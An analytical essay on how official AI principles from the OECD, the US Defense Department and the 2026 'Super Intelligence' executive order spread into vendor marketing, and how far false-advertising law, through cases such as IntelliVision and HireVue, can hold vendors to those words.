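# How official AI principles spread into marketing, and whether they constrain anyone

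## AI principles and three views of what their spread does

AI principles are published lists of values, such as fairness or accountability, that a government, company or other body says should govern artificial intelligence. Companies that sell AI now use much of the same vocabulary in their brochures. Workday's March 2026 datasheet, *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, is a typical example. Workday sells personnel software to employers, and its subsidiary HiredScore makes a tool that compares applications with the jobs they are for. Workday writes that it develops its AI to be "safe and secure, human-centered, transparent, and explainable."

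Nearly all of this has an official counterpart. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, has principles called "Transparency and explainability" and "Robustness, security and safety". A third was called "Human-centered values and fairness" in the 2019 version, whose headings appear in the HR Policy Association's *OECD Releases Recommendations for Responsible Stewardship of Artificial Intelligence*. The datasheet does not cite the OECD, and other bodies use the same words, so the match is evidence only of a shared vocabulary.

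A buyer can do very little with Workday's sentence alone, because it contains no test that a product could fail and doesn't say to whom the system is explainable. Further down the same datasheet, Workday makes much more specific claims. It says that HiredScore's software never uses a candidate's exact address, ignores the name of the university and keeps data on gender and race out of the scores. A buyer can ask for proof of those claims, write them into a contract or pay someone to check them. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment guide* (2025) gives employers examples of acceptable evidence for a supplier's claims about its system. Some vendors volunteer evidence. ADP, a payroll company with a similar tool for ranking applicants, writes that its principles keep outcomes "fair, transparent and accountable at every step", and it also reports that an independent auditor in 2024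 found no statistical evidence of bias in the tool's recommendations. A buyer can ask to see that audit and question its method.

It is less clear what a court could do. Workday is already being sued over its screening software in the federal case *Mobley v. Workday*. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company must face claims that the software weeded out applicants in violation of California law and the federal ban on disability discrimination, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Those claims rest on discrimination law, not on whether Workday's marketing was true. It was Workday that brought up responsible AI, responding to the ruling that it tests its products rigorously "as part of our Responsible AI program". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November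 the company asked the judge to refuse class certification and to break up an age-discrimination group that more than 15,000 people have joined, describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

If a customer or regulator challenged the sales sentence itself, though, the document that supplied its vocabulary would not help them much, at least not directly, because of the kind of document it is.

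### What the principles are and what force they have

The OECD's list is the best-known official one and the first that governments agreed among themselves. A group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare it, and OECD ministers adopted it that May as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month later the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, by which time the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, the European Union among them. The five values, under their current names, are these:

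- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities.
- **Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** This covers the rule of law, non-discrimination, data protection and labour rights, with safeguards such as human oversight.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should get enough information to challenge its output.
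- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire them.
- **Accountability.** Those who build and run AI systems should answer for them, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every stage.

The OECD describes its Recommendations as "not legally binding", unlike its Decisions, which bind members, but says they express a political commitment and carry an expectation that adherents will do their best. The AI principles are a Recommendation and therefore soft law, meaning norms that no court enforces directly, such as principles, pledges and voluntary standards. The softness is deliberate, and Giardini and Fritz (2024), who compare AI rules across countries, explain that it leaves each government free to fit the principles into its own regulation.

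The Recommendation is also addressed mainly to governments. Only governments and bodies such as the EU adhere to it, and AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying primarily to government. It does call on all "AI actors", a term that covers any company that deploys or operates AI, to implement the principles according to their roles, but a vendor that repeats the wording has not made a commitment to the OECD.

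Soft law can still become binding. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their legislative and regulatory frameworks and guidance. This is real uptake, but the definition is the least demanding part of the document, since it imposes no duty until someone attaches one to it.

Marketing copy leaves out much of the detail in the principles. For the OECD, transparency includes giving people adversely affected by a system the information they need to contest the result. Workday's HiredScore datasheet promises that the software's decision-making "can be inspected and defended", which helps the employer who may have to defend it. The datasheet mentions no way for a rejected applicant to contest a score, though that may be the employer's job. Either way, the two texts use "transparency"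 to mean rather different things. The OECD's requirements are also heavily qualified: information should be "appropriate to the context", and plain explanations are due "where feasible and useful". A company accused of falling short could therefore find a reading under which it had complied.

Commercial use of this language fits one of the aims the OECD's ministers gave for adopting the text, "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", so it is not a misappropriation. Vendors do compete this way. Eightfold, another seller of hiring software, tells prospective customers that the "AI-powered" label no longer sets a product apart and that being responsible and trustworthy does.

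Other bodies issue other kinds of principles. Government departments write them for their own systems. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* starts from the US Defense Department's five terms: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. AI laboratories write them for their own products. Google's *Our approach to facial recognition* applies the company's AI Principles to face-related technology, which it says must be fair. Industry associations write them for their members. Biometric Update's *Guide for ethical, legal use of facial recognition published by BSIA* reports that the British Security Industry Association followed the OECD's recommendations in producing a 16-page guide to the ethical and legal use of automated facial recognition. Technical frameworks turn values into procedures that an outsider can assess. Workday's *Responsible AI Practices* says that the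 cybersecurity firm Coalfire evaluated the company's processes against one of them, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework.

An outside assessment of this last kind is worth more than a list of values, but is easy to overinterpret. In *Why You Can Trust Our AI* (2026), the surveillance-camera maker Hanwha Vision announces certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and in the same summary speaks of "eliminating bias". The certificate covers how the company runs its AI work, not how often its cameras misidentify people.

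### Greenwashing, ethics washing and AI washing

Critics have several related terms for claims that overstate the facts. The oldest is greenwashing, which means presenting a product or company as better for the environment than it is. *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022) traces the term to the biologist Jay Westerveld, who coined it in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet when the hotels' own aim was to cut their laundry bills. Reusing towels does save water, but the request gave guests a misleading impression of the hotel. The charge of greenwashing has therefore covered literally true statements from the beginning.

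Ethics washing is using talk of ethics to gain trust or avoid regulation without acting accordingly. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, gives the example of a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits behind it. AI washing is misstating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do, as when a seller rebrands a fixed-rule workflow as "AI-powered" (Elsayed, 2026). An engineer with access to the product could settle an accusation of AI washing, but an accusation of ethics washing requires evidence of how the organisation behaves, because the technology may perform exactly as advertised. For example, a firm could sell accurate face recognition while ignoring its published pledge to respect privacy.

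Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between these. Seele and Schultz prefer a single term, machinewashing, which they define as a strategy of misleading communication or action about ethical AI. They develop the concept by analogy, asking which findings from business research on greenwashing also apply to AI. Their model begins with antecedents (uncertain regulation, pressure from activists and the press), followed by company goals such as reputation and legitimacy, the practices themselves, and their outcomes. They argue that a company can mislead through words, images and seals, omission, symbolic action, lobbying, and the AI system itself.

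Misleading people through the AI system itself has no counterpart in greenwashing. A vendor can use intellectual property law to withhold its code, or change what a product does through a software update after the buyer has inspected it. Seele and Schultz add that the harms are harder to see than an oil spill and that AI has fewer dedicated watchdogs than the environment does. These are good reasons to expect machinewashing to be hard to detect, but a conceptual model cannot show how common it is.

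The model is also rather broad. Its category of misleading through AI includes deepfakes, where somebody uses AI to deceive, which is different from deceiving people about whether one's AI is ethical. The model also includes IBM's slogan that its Watson system was "helping doctors outthink cancer", which is a claim about capability and so a candidate for AI washing. And the definition makes machinewashing a strategy, so it is unclear what to call a company whose marketing staff believe their own copy.

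Seele and Schultz's examples of vague claims, the equivalents of "eco-friendly" and "all-natural", include "explainable AI", "fair AI" and "trustworthy AI". The last is the OECD's own phrase and appears in the title of its first section. So 47 adherents have endorsed a term that Seele and Schultz use as an example of a claim without specific meaning. Both the adherents and Seele and Schultz can be right, because the OECD explains over several pages what it means by "trustworthy", while a vendor may use the word without explanation.

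Elsayed's typology stretches the neighbouring term instead. It sorts AI washing into four categories:

| Category | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Marketing and branding | Labels a product "AI-powered" when it contains little or no AI |
| Technical capability inflation | Passes off basic automation, or modest machine learning, as something far more advanced |
| Strategic signalling | Announces AI projects or partnerships mainly for their symbolic value |
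| Governance and ethical AI washing | Declares principles of responsible AI without the means to carry them out |

The last of these is ethics washing under another name. Elsayed considers it the most harmful of the four because it exploits ethical concern while doing little about the risks. That may be so, but treating it as a form of AI washing conflates two separate issues. A regulator can determine whether a product contains machine learning, but proving that a company lied about this doesn't show whether the company honours its principles.

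### The three views

Consumer advocates, some regulators and scholars of soft law hold that the spread of official wording creates enforceable obligations. Nobody can sue a vendor for disregarding the OECD's AI principles, but once the vendor tells customers that its product is fair or explainable, advertising and contract law can apply to that statement. People who hold this view therefore welcome repetition, because every brochure adds to the claims a company can be held to. ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, similarly advises buyers to look for suppliers that have signed the G7's code of conduct on AI or the EU's AI Pact, saying that such commitments "require specific actions and accountability measures". Some vendors advertise these commitments. Milestone Systems, for example, was the first maker of video management software to adopt the G7 code, according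 to SecurityInfoWatch's *Industry Steps Up to Make AI Safe and Ethical*.

Critics of principle-based ethics hold that the words lose their meaning as they spread, because once every company calls itself responsible and transparent, the terms no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, quoted on the Carnegie Council's page about ethics washing, said in 2021 that of the many initiatives on AI ethics "few have managed to make any real impact". Cadient's *Responsible AI & Fair Hiring Practices* contains the kind of sentence these critics have in mind. In one line, the company, which sells hiring software, says it is aligned with two employment regulators, a consumer regulator, a disability statute, two standards bodies and "global privacy guidance".

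Civil liberties groups and critics of corporate ethics hold that the words give cover, above all to surveillance products, by reassuring buyers and the public and persuading legislators that binding rules can wait. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted by Seele and Schultz, wrote that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time". Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, calls the result a tool of distraction for avoiding legal regulation. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies have used the language of ethics to support deregulation, but warns against dismissing moral philosophy itself as a façade. The view that the words give cover is in some tension with the charge that they are empty, though both are hostile to corporate ethics. Official wording can work as cover only if some buyers or legislators still believe it, because words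 that had lost all meaning for everyone would reassure nobody.

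## How the wording travels from governments and laboratories to vendors

All three views assume that vendors get their vocabulary from official documents. The US Defense Department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) are a good test of this, because the drafting is on the public record and "governable" is an unusual word. A vendor that calls its product governable probably got the word from the department's list, whereas a more common word like "fair" could have come from anywhere.

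### Two versions of the same five principles

In the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, the annual defense policy law, Congress made a senior official responsible for developing ethical and legal policies on military AI. The Department of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory committee led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose principles. The work took 12 months. According to the Board's *AI Principles* of October 2019, it held two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI specialists and two practical exercises with defense officials, and a working group that included partner countries met 13 times. The Board also held dozens of interviews with philosophers, human rights experts and venture capitalists.

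The department adopted the principles in February 2020. It kept all five headings but rewrote the sentence under each one, as a comparison with the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* shows:

| Principle | Proposed, October 2019 | Adopted, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" answer for the development, deployment, use "and outcomes" of AI systems | "DoD personnel" answer for development, deployment and use, and exercise "care" as well as judgment |
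| Equitable | Deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Deliberate steps to "minimize" unintended bias, with no mention of harm |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" have an appropriate understanding of the technology | "Relevant personnel" have that understanding |
| Reliable | Testing covers safety, security and "robustness" | Testing covers safety, security and "effectiveness" |
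| Governable | Systems avoid "unintended harm or disruption", and a human or an automatic mechanism can shut down those that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Systems avoid "unintended consequences", and the department can shut down those that show "unintended behavior" |

Replacing "avoid" with "minimize" partly weakened the principle, because a system that still shows some bias after an honest effort to reduce it satisfies the second wording more easily. But the Board had asked only for "deliberate steps" to avoid bias, which already required effort rather than success, and nobody knows how to build a system with no unintended bias. The department also dropped the Board's clause limiting the principle to bias that harms people. The adopted principle therefore covers more kinds of bias but demands less in each case.

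Two other cuts concern accountability. The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems, but the adopted text covers only development, deployment and use. Removing "outcomes" is odd if, as one could argue, responsibility for using a weapon already includes responsibility for what it does. The Board also named a specific danger, that a system might escalate a conflict. The adopted text's "unintended behavior" includes escalation, but a tester who reads only that version has no particular reason to look for it.

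Not every change weakened the text. The department changed the Board's "should" to "will", as one would expect when advice becomes policy. The Board asked only that technical experts understand a system, whereas the department's "relevant personnel" may include the soldier who operates it. But the department decides who is relevant.

The department announced the adoption without mentioning any of these edits. The government had kept the headings but changed every sentence beneath them within four months, before any vendor could simplify the wording. A company that repeats only the five adjectives could mean either version, and it leaves out the Board's warning that "some principles may override others" depending on context. A promise to "minimize unintended bias" more likely comes from the 2020 text.

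### How a law firm passed the principles on

Contractors often learn about a new policy from summaries that law firms send to their clients. Morrison Foerster's *Department of Defense Adopts AI Ethical Principles* (2020), published three weeks after the announcement, called the adoption "a message to defense contractors" that they must bring ethics into their technology if they were not already doing so. The firm described the principles as values that companies must build into anything they want to sell to the department, and it expected the adoption to materially change how the department buys AI.

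The law firm added the word "must". None of the five adopted sentences mentions contractors, and a company breaks no rule by ignoring them unless the department writes them into a contract. Still, the firm's reading of what a customer would want was sensible, because a department that has promised auditable methods and data sources can't keep that promise if its suppliers refuse to disclose theirs.

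Morrison Foerster changed the content slightly in retelling it. It explained the first principle as keeping "humans in the loop", which is more specific than the adopted text's "judgment and care". It also gave only one definition of AI from the 2019 Act, although the Board had counted five and found problems with each.

Developers typically regard their source code as proprietary, and Morrison Foerster wrote that it was unclear how the department would reconcile this with traceability. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis by a lawyer in the US armed forces, describes the same conflict from the companies' side. Bowne surveyed decision-makers at commercial AI firms and then held 15 interviews. Intellectual property came up more than any other subject. Several interviewees said their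 firms would refuse a contract that gave the government unlimited rights to their software. They generally accepted that the department might need access to a model's training data to check for bias, but they expected fair compensation and special protections in return. A company that advertises its AI as traceable may therefore still want payment before giving a customer the access needed to trace it.

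### Four ways the words spread

Wording reaches vendors by at least four routes, which differ mainly in how much anyone checks.

The Defense Department's principles worked as a procurement signal, showing vendors what a large customer was looking for, and the law firm's bulletin documents how that signal passed from buyer to seller. Such a signal is strong for companies that depend on government work and much weaker for others. Bowne's interviewees said that commercial AI firms do not typically respond to the department's requests for proposals, and one compared the process to a fisherman casting a line into a pool that held only other fishermen.

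A company can also sign or endorse a document written by others, as the software maker Milestone Systems did when it adopted the G7's code of conduct on AI. Signing ties the company to a particular text on a particular date, so outsiders can compare that text with the company's behaviour. It doesn't guarantee that the company will adopt the document's wording. Leaders from Google and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, according to *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026). Yet executives of Google's parent company, Alphabet, still spoke of "AI" on their next earnings call, as CNBC found in an analysis that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays from MIT Technology Review.

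Companies can have an outside assessor certify them against a technical standard, as the camera maker Hanwha Vision did with ISO/IEC 42001. Standards probably spread wording more uniformly than pledges do, because every certified company has met the same requirements and can cite the same standard number.

Finally, companies imitate peers they respect. In the best recent example, Elon Musk announced on October 4, 2026 that SpaceX's AI unit would become SpaceXSI instead of SpaceXAI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) links this to President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Five days later Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, announced that its AIForce platform was now SIForce. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump's push*, presents Benioff as following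 Musk.

That may be right, but the day before Benioff's announcement Trump had written that anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" is "THE ENEMY". Benioff may have been responding to the president rather than imitating Musk. Imitation is the hardest of the four routes to prove, because it leaves no contract, signature or certificate, and pressure on two companies at once can produce the same sequence of events.

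### Why similar wording does not prove copying

When a vendor's AI principles resemble official ones, it is usually hard to tell why. One writer may have copied the other, both may have used a third list, or both may have been thinking about the same faults in the same technology. Governments can also borrow from industry. The Defense Innovation Board had members from industry, interviewed technologists and business leaders, and included an appendix on other organisations' AI principles with its own. If a technology company's principles resemble the Pentagon's, that may be partly because the Pentagon's drew on ideas from industry.

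Some of the people Bowne interviewed were not familiar with the Defense Department's ethical principles, but all of them named practices that match: reducing unintended bias, an emphasis on safety and reliability, transparency and auditability, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Those who had never read the principles cannot have knowingly copied them, though they could have absorbed the ideas from customers, colleagues or the trade press.

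Bowne's summary may also make the match look a little closer than it was in the interviews. His phrase for the last practice, the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems showing unintended behaviour, comes almost word for word from the 2020 text, and the interviewees may have put it quite differently. Bowne observed that they all used the word "ethics" without sharing a clear idea of what it meant, and that no industry standard existed for developing AI ethically. Fifteen interviews from before February 2023 are also a small and fairly old sample for an industry that has changed so much since.

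Ethics mattered less to these firms than business did. None of the interviewees called military use an absolute deal-breaker, and a few treated ethics as a commercial question, worrying that lethal uses of their technology could drive away civilian customers. That worry gives a company a reason to adopt ethical language regardless of what the Pentagon publishes.

A larger comparison of texts comes from facial recognition. Domin and Miller, in *Principles for facial recognition technology*, collected 25 documents of ethical guidance that American organisations, or international ones with American members, published between January 2016 and June 2021. They searched the web with ten phrases such as "facial recognition principles", went through an existing inventory of AI guidelines and followed up citations. They then coded individual recommendations and grouped these step by step into broader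 themes, without fixing the themes in advance. Eight emerged. The table gives the number of documents in which each one appears:

| Theme | Civil society (11) | Government (5) | Private sector (9) | All (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 11 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
| Responsibility | 11 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
| Accuracy and performance | 10 | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| Accountability | 11 | 5 | 6 | 22 |
| Transparency | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
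| Lawful use | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| Fairness | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Purpose limitation | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

Overall agreement is high, with even the least common theme appearing in 72% of the documents. But the differences between the groups suggest that companies did not copy governments. Eight of the nine private-sector documents cover fairness, against two of the five government ones, so the companies must have found that theme elsewhere. Purpose limitation, the idea that an organisation should use face recognition only for specified purposes, appears in four of the five government documents but fewer than half of the private-sector ones. It is also the theme most likely to restrict what a vendor's customers can do with the product. This is only a hint that companies take up the principles that burden them least, because one or two documents could change the pattern in groups this small.

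The agreement is easy to overrate. Domin and Miller searched for documents about ethics and principles, so they were likely to find ethical vocabulary. Their civil-society group also includes the Security Industry Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, which makes it less independent of the industry than readers might assume. Domin works at IBM, and the sample includes an IBM document, but readers can check the counts against the published list.

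The themes are also broad enough to group a legal limit with a compliment to potential customers. Under privacy, Domin and Miller cite the National League of Cities on the constitutional protection against unlawful police searches, and SAFR, a face-recognition vendor, which wrote that education leaders are "equally vigilant" about protecting privacy in schools. Both statements count towards the 25 out of 25.

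### "Super Intelligence"

Official wording is easier to trace when a government suddenly introduces a term that hardly anyone else uses in the same sense. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling all federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. The order defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In the technology industry, "superintelligence" is usually one word and means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A company that starts using the capitalised two-word version for ordinary AI products therefore very likely got it from the White House.

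The definition may still change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. So far the order has changed only the name, and nothing about the technology it covers. Almost the reverse happened to the Pentagon's principles, which kept their headings while their content changed.

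Even agencies under direct orders have been inconsistent. The State Department went furthest. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal cable extends the term to emails, speeches and official titles. But the department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it the flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then, further down, uses "AI" four times, according to Giella. The Pentagon announced an initiative in the old terminology a day after the order, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer regulator, wrote "superintelligence" as one word (both examples are from Newsroom America's summary). By late November the Pentagon had rebranded its AI office as the SIO and redesigned its website. Experts quoted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization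 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) wanted the office to publish more about itself, as it had under its old name.

The order does not bind private companies, and their response has depended a lot on their audience. Representatives of AI companies who did not agree to speak on the record told Lawler they planned to say "SI" when meeting the president and working with the federal government. Others did not expect the term to catch on outside those settings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has gone further and calls data centers "super intelligence factories". When he said "AI" at a White House panel, he corrected himself and added, "I am going to get good at this."

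On the third-quarter earnings calls, CNBC found that only Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the new term consistently. Zuckerberg's usage is weak evidence of official influence, because he was using "superintelligence" as a brand long before the order. Executives at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet kept saying "AI". Public opinion gave them little reason to change. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

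Government contractors have stronger reasons to adopt the government's wording. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities, according to Newsroom America, and a bidder would naturally repeat the customer's phrase. Contractors' advisers picked up the term quickly. The law firm Wiley sent its clients an alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, as Morrison Foerster had done for the five principles. In the contracting trade press, Edwards (2026) writes of American leadership in super intelligence as if that were the usual name for AI, in *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

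A search of news coverage in early December 2026 found no defense contractors that had yet changed their own marketing in the same way. But news coverage could easily miss an unannounced edit to a product page, and contractors may be using the term in bids that the public never sees. Vendors with several government customers also have a reason to wait. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does, so a company that sells to both would need separate marketing materials for each.

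SIForce is the clearest case of the new term reaching a commercial product. Stan, citing Business Insider, points out that a new name does not show that the software meets the usual standard for superintelligence. It doesn't have to under the order's definition, which covers any AI product. A customer who knows the word from the technology industry could still take the name as a claim that the software outperforms people.

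## The case that borrowed wording binds: false advertising law

Advertising law deals with how a reasonable customer would understand a name like SIForce, and it gives the best support for the view that borrowed wording creates obligations. A vendor may ignore the OECD's principles, but once it tells customers that its product is free of bias, it has made a factual claim about the product. If the claim misleads them, it makes no difference whether the words came from the OECD, the Pentagon or the vendor's own marketing staff. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce that ban, so a disappointed customer can complain to the agency but can't sue under the Act.

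The FTC has already enforced one set of voluntary official principles in this way. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could receive personal data from Europe by certifying that they followed the Safe Harbor principles. The US government had negotiated these principles with the European Commission, and they covered notice, choice and security, among other subjects. The FTC treated a false claim to comply as deception. In 2011 it accused Google of breaking the principles on notice and choice when it used Gmail data to launch a social network called Buzz. Google settled and accepted a 20-year order. A year later it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated that order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

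AI vendors' promises are less clear. A company in Safe Harbor certified every year that it followed a specific text, so there was little doubt about what it had promised. Most AI vendors use the vocabulary of official principles without naming a document, so the FTC would have to establish what they promised before it could show that they broke it.

### The deception test

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official, explains how the test works in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, which criticises the agency's latest AI proposal.

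The agency must first identify a representation, an omission or a practice. This is easy when the advertiser says something outright, but advertisements can also mislead by implication. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 1992, Kraft had advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk. Each slice was made with that much milk, but processing destroyed some of the calcium, and the FTC found that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. Sayyed points out that the commissioners may rely on their own reading only when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Otherwise they need outside evidence of how people understand it, such as a survey.

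The representation must also be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC does not have to find anyone who was fooled, as the media-policy group Free Press (2026) notes, and the company's motive is irrelevant. When an advertiser targets a specialised audience, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that audience would understand the claim. This matters for AI because the buyer is often a personnel department or a police force. A professional buyer may read "traceable" as a reference to a known requirement, but may also be quicker to dismiss a slogan.

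The last element is materiality, which means the claim is likely to affect people's choices. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about central matters, such as safety or performance, are material. Under the 1983 statement, the agency is to use "special caution" with other implied claims.

The FTC also applies a rule known as substantiation, which requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends on factors including the kind of claim, the harm a false one would do and what experts in the field would consider adequate. The agency can therefore win without proving that a claim is false, because making it without adequate support is already deceptive. This is a considerable advantage for claims about AI, since outsiders may have no access to a vendor's software, but the FTC can ask the vendor for its test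 results.

None of this applies to puffery, which Sayyed describes as obviously exaggerated language that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. The FTC also generally leaves alone subjective claims and honestly stated opinions, since nobody can show them to be true or false.

Two phrases from AI marketing come out very differently:

| | "Zero gender or racial bias" | "Committed to responsible AI" |
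|---|---|---|
| What the vendor claims | A measurable property of the product | An attitude of the company |
| What would show it to be misleading | Different error rates for different groups | Nothing obvious, unless buyers take it to imply something specific, such as regular testing |
| Whether it is material | The FTC presumes so | The FTC would probably have to show it |
| What evidence the vendor needs | Reliable tests across the groups | Unclear, because no agreed test exists |

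The first phrase is plainly actionable because "zero" is a number that a single well-designed test can disprove. The second is probably puffery, though the FTC could try to make a case. It might survey buyers and find that most take "committed to responsible AI" to mean that the company tests its products for bias. If the company did no testing, the agency could argue that the company had made an implied claim without support. Context would matter too, since the slogan looks more like a summary of facts at the top of a list of audits than beside a photograph of an office worker.

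This gives vendors an incentive to replace specific claims with vague ones, which lowers their legal risk but leaves customers with less information. Deception law penalises only unsupported claims, however, so a vendor can safely publish a specific claim that its tests support. Workday's statement that HiredScore ignores the name of an applicant's university is specific enough to enforce, but Workday risks no penalty for making it if it is true. The law works best on vendors that want to sound more precise than their rivals.

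### IntelliVision

The phrase "zero gender or racial bias" comes from a case against IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, California, that sells face-recognition software for home security systems and smart-home panels. In December 2024 the FTC accused it of making false, misleading or unsupported claims about this software. IntelliVision had told customers that few competing products were as accurate, that the software showed no bias by gender or race, that it had learned from millions of faces, and that nobody could trick it with a photograph or video. According to the complaint, the company had no evidence for the claim about bias and too little for the one about photographs. The training images showed only about 100,000 people, and the company had used technology to generate variants of those images.

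Quartz reports that the claims went back about six years. *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, from Biometric Update, adds that government tests had found different match rates for different demographic groups, so anyone who checked could have found reason to doubt the word "zero".

Andrew Ferguson, then one of five commissioners and now the FTC's chairman, agreed with the complaint but wrote separately about the meaning of "bias". He argued that if IntelliVision had a particular meaning in mind, it should have said so, and that because it left the word undefined, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. One such interpretation is that the software's rates of false positives (matching two different people) and false negatives (failing to match two images of the same person) are each the same for every group.

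Ferguson was writing only for himself, but his reasoning could create legal risk for vendors that borrow official wording. Computer scientists define fairness in many ways, and they have proved that when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, some common definitions cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. A vendor that promises a "fair" risk score without saying which definition it means might have to support interpretations that no product could satisfy together. But "zero bias" is an absolute claim, and a court might well dismiss an unexplained "fair" as puffery before asking which definition applied.

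The FTC finalized its order in January 2025 by a 5–0 vote, after receiving no public comments. The order forbids IntelliVision from misrepresenting how accurate its face recognition is, how well it performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and how well it detects attempts to fool it. The company also may not make any claim about accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing to support the claim. The order runs for 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and each violation could cost up to $51,744.

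The FTC announced no fine for the past claims and no requirement to make the software less biased. IntelliVision can sell the same product if it stops praising it without evidence. A year earlier, the FTC had barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, but there it objected to how Rite Aid had used the technology. When the agency objects only to a company's claims, as it did with IntelliVision, it tends to restrict what the company can claim in the future.

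### HireVue and the OECD principles

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, once tried to enforce the OECD principles without relying on a company's advertising. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the group filed a complaint with the FTC in November 2019 about HireVue, whose software scored video interviews for more than 700 employers. HireVue collected tens of thousands of data points from each interview, and facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. Candidates could not see their scores or learn how the software calculated them.

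Part of the complaint was an ordinary deception claim. HireVue said it did not use "facial recognition technology", yet it analysed faces. EPIC relied on an FTC definition broad enough to include technology that reads expressions or emotions. HireVue could have replied that most people take facial recognition to mean identifying someone, which its software did not do. The outcome would have depended on how reasonable employers and applicants understood the phrase.

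EPIC's more ambitious argument was that HireVue's practices were unfair, which Section 5 prohibits separately from deception. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may consider "established public policies" when it judges unfairness. EPIC argued that the OECD principles were such policies because the United States had endorsed them, and that HireVue had violated four of the five. For example, HireVue's secrecy about scores was hard to reconcile with the principle that people harmed by an AI system's output should be able to challenge it. On this theory, HireVue had to meet the OECD's standards whether or not it had mentioned them to customers.

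The statute leaves little room for that. Under a 1994 amendment, the FTC may consider established public policies alongside all other evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. EPIC would still have had to prove the injury to job applicants independently, and the OECD principles could only have served as supporting evidence. The principles also probably don't count as established policy. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said it would look for policies in formal sources such as statutes and court decisions. The OECD's text was a non-binding recommendation, and it was less than six months old when EPIC filed.

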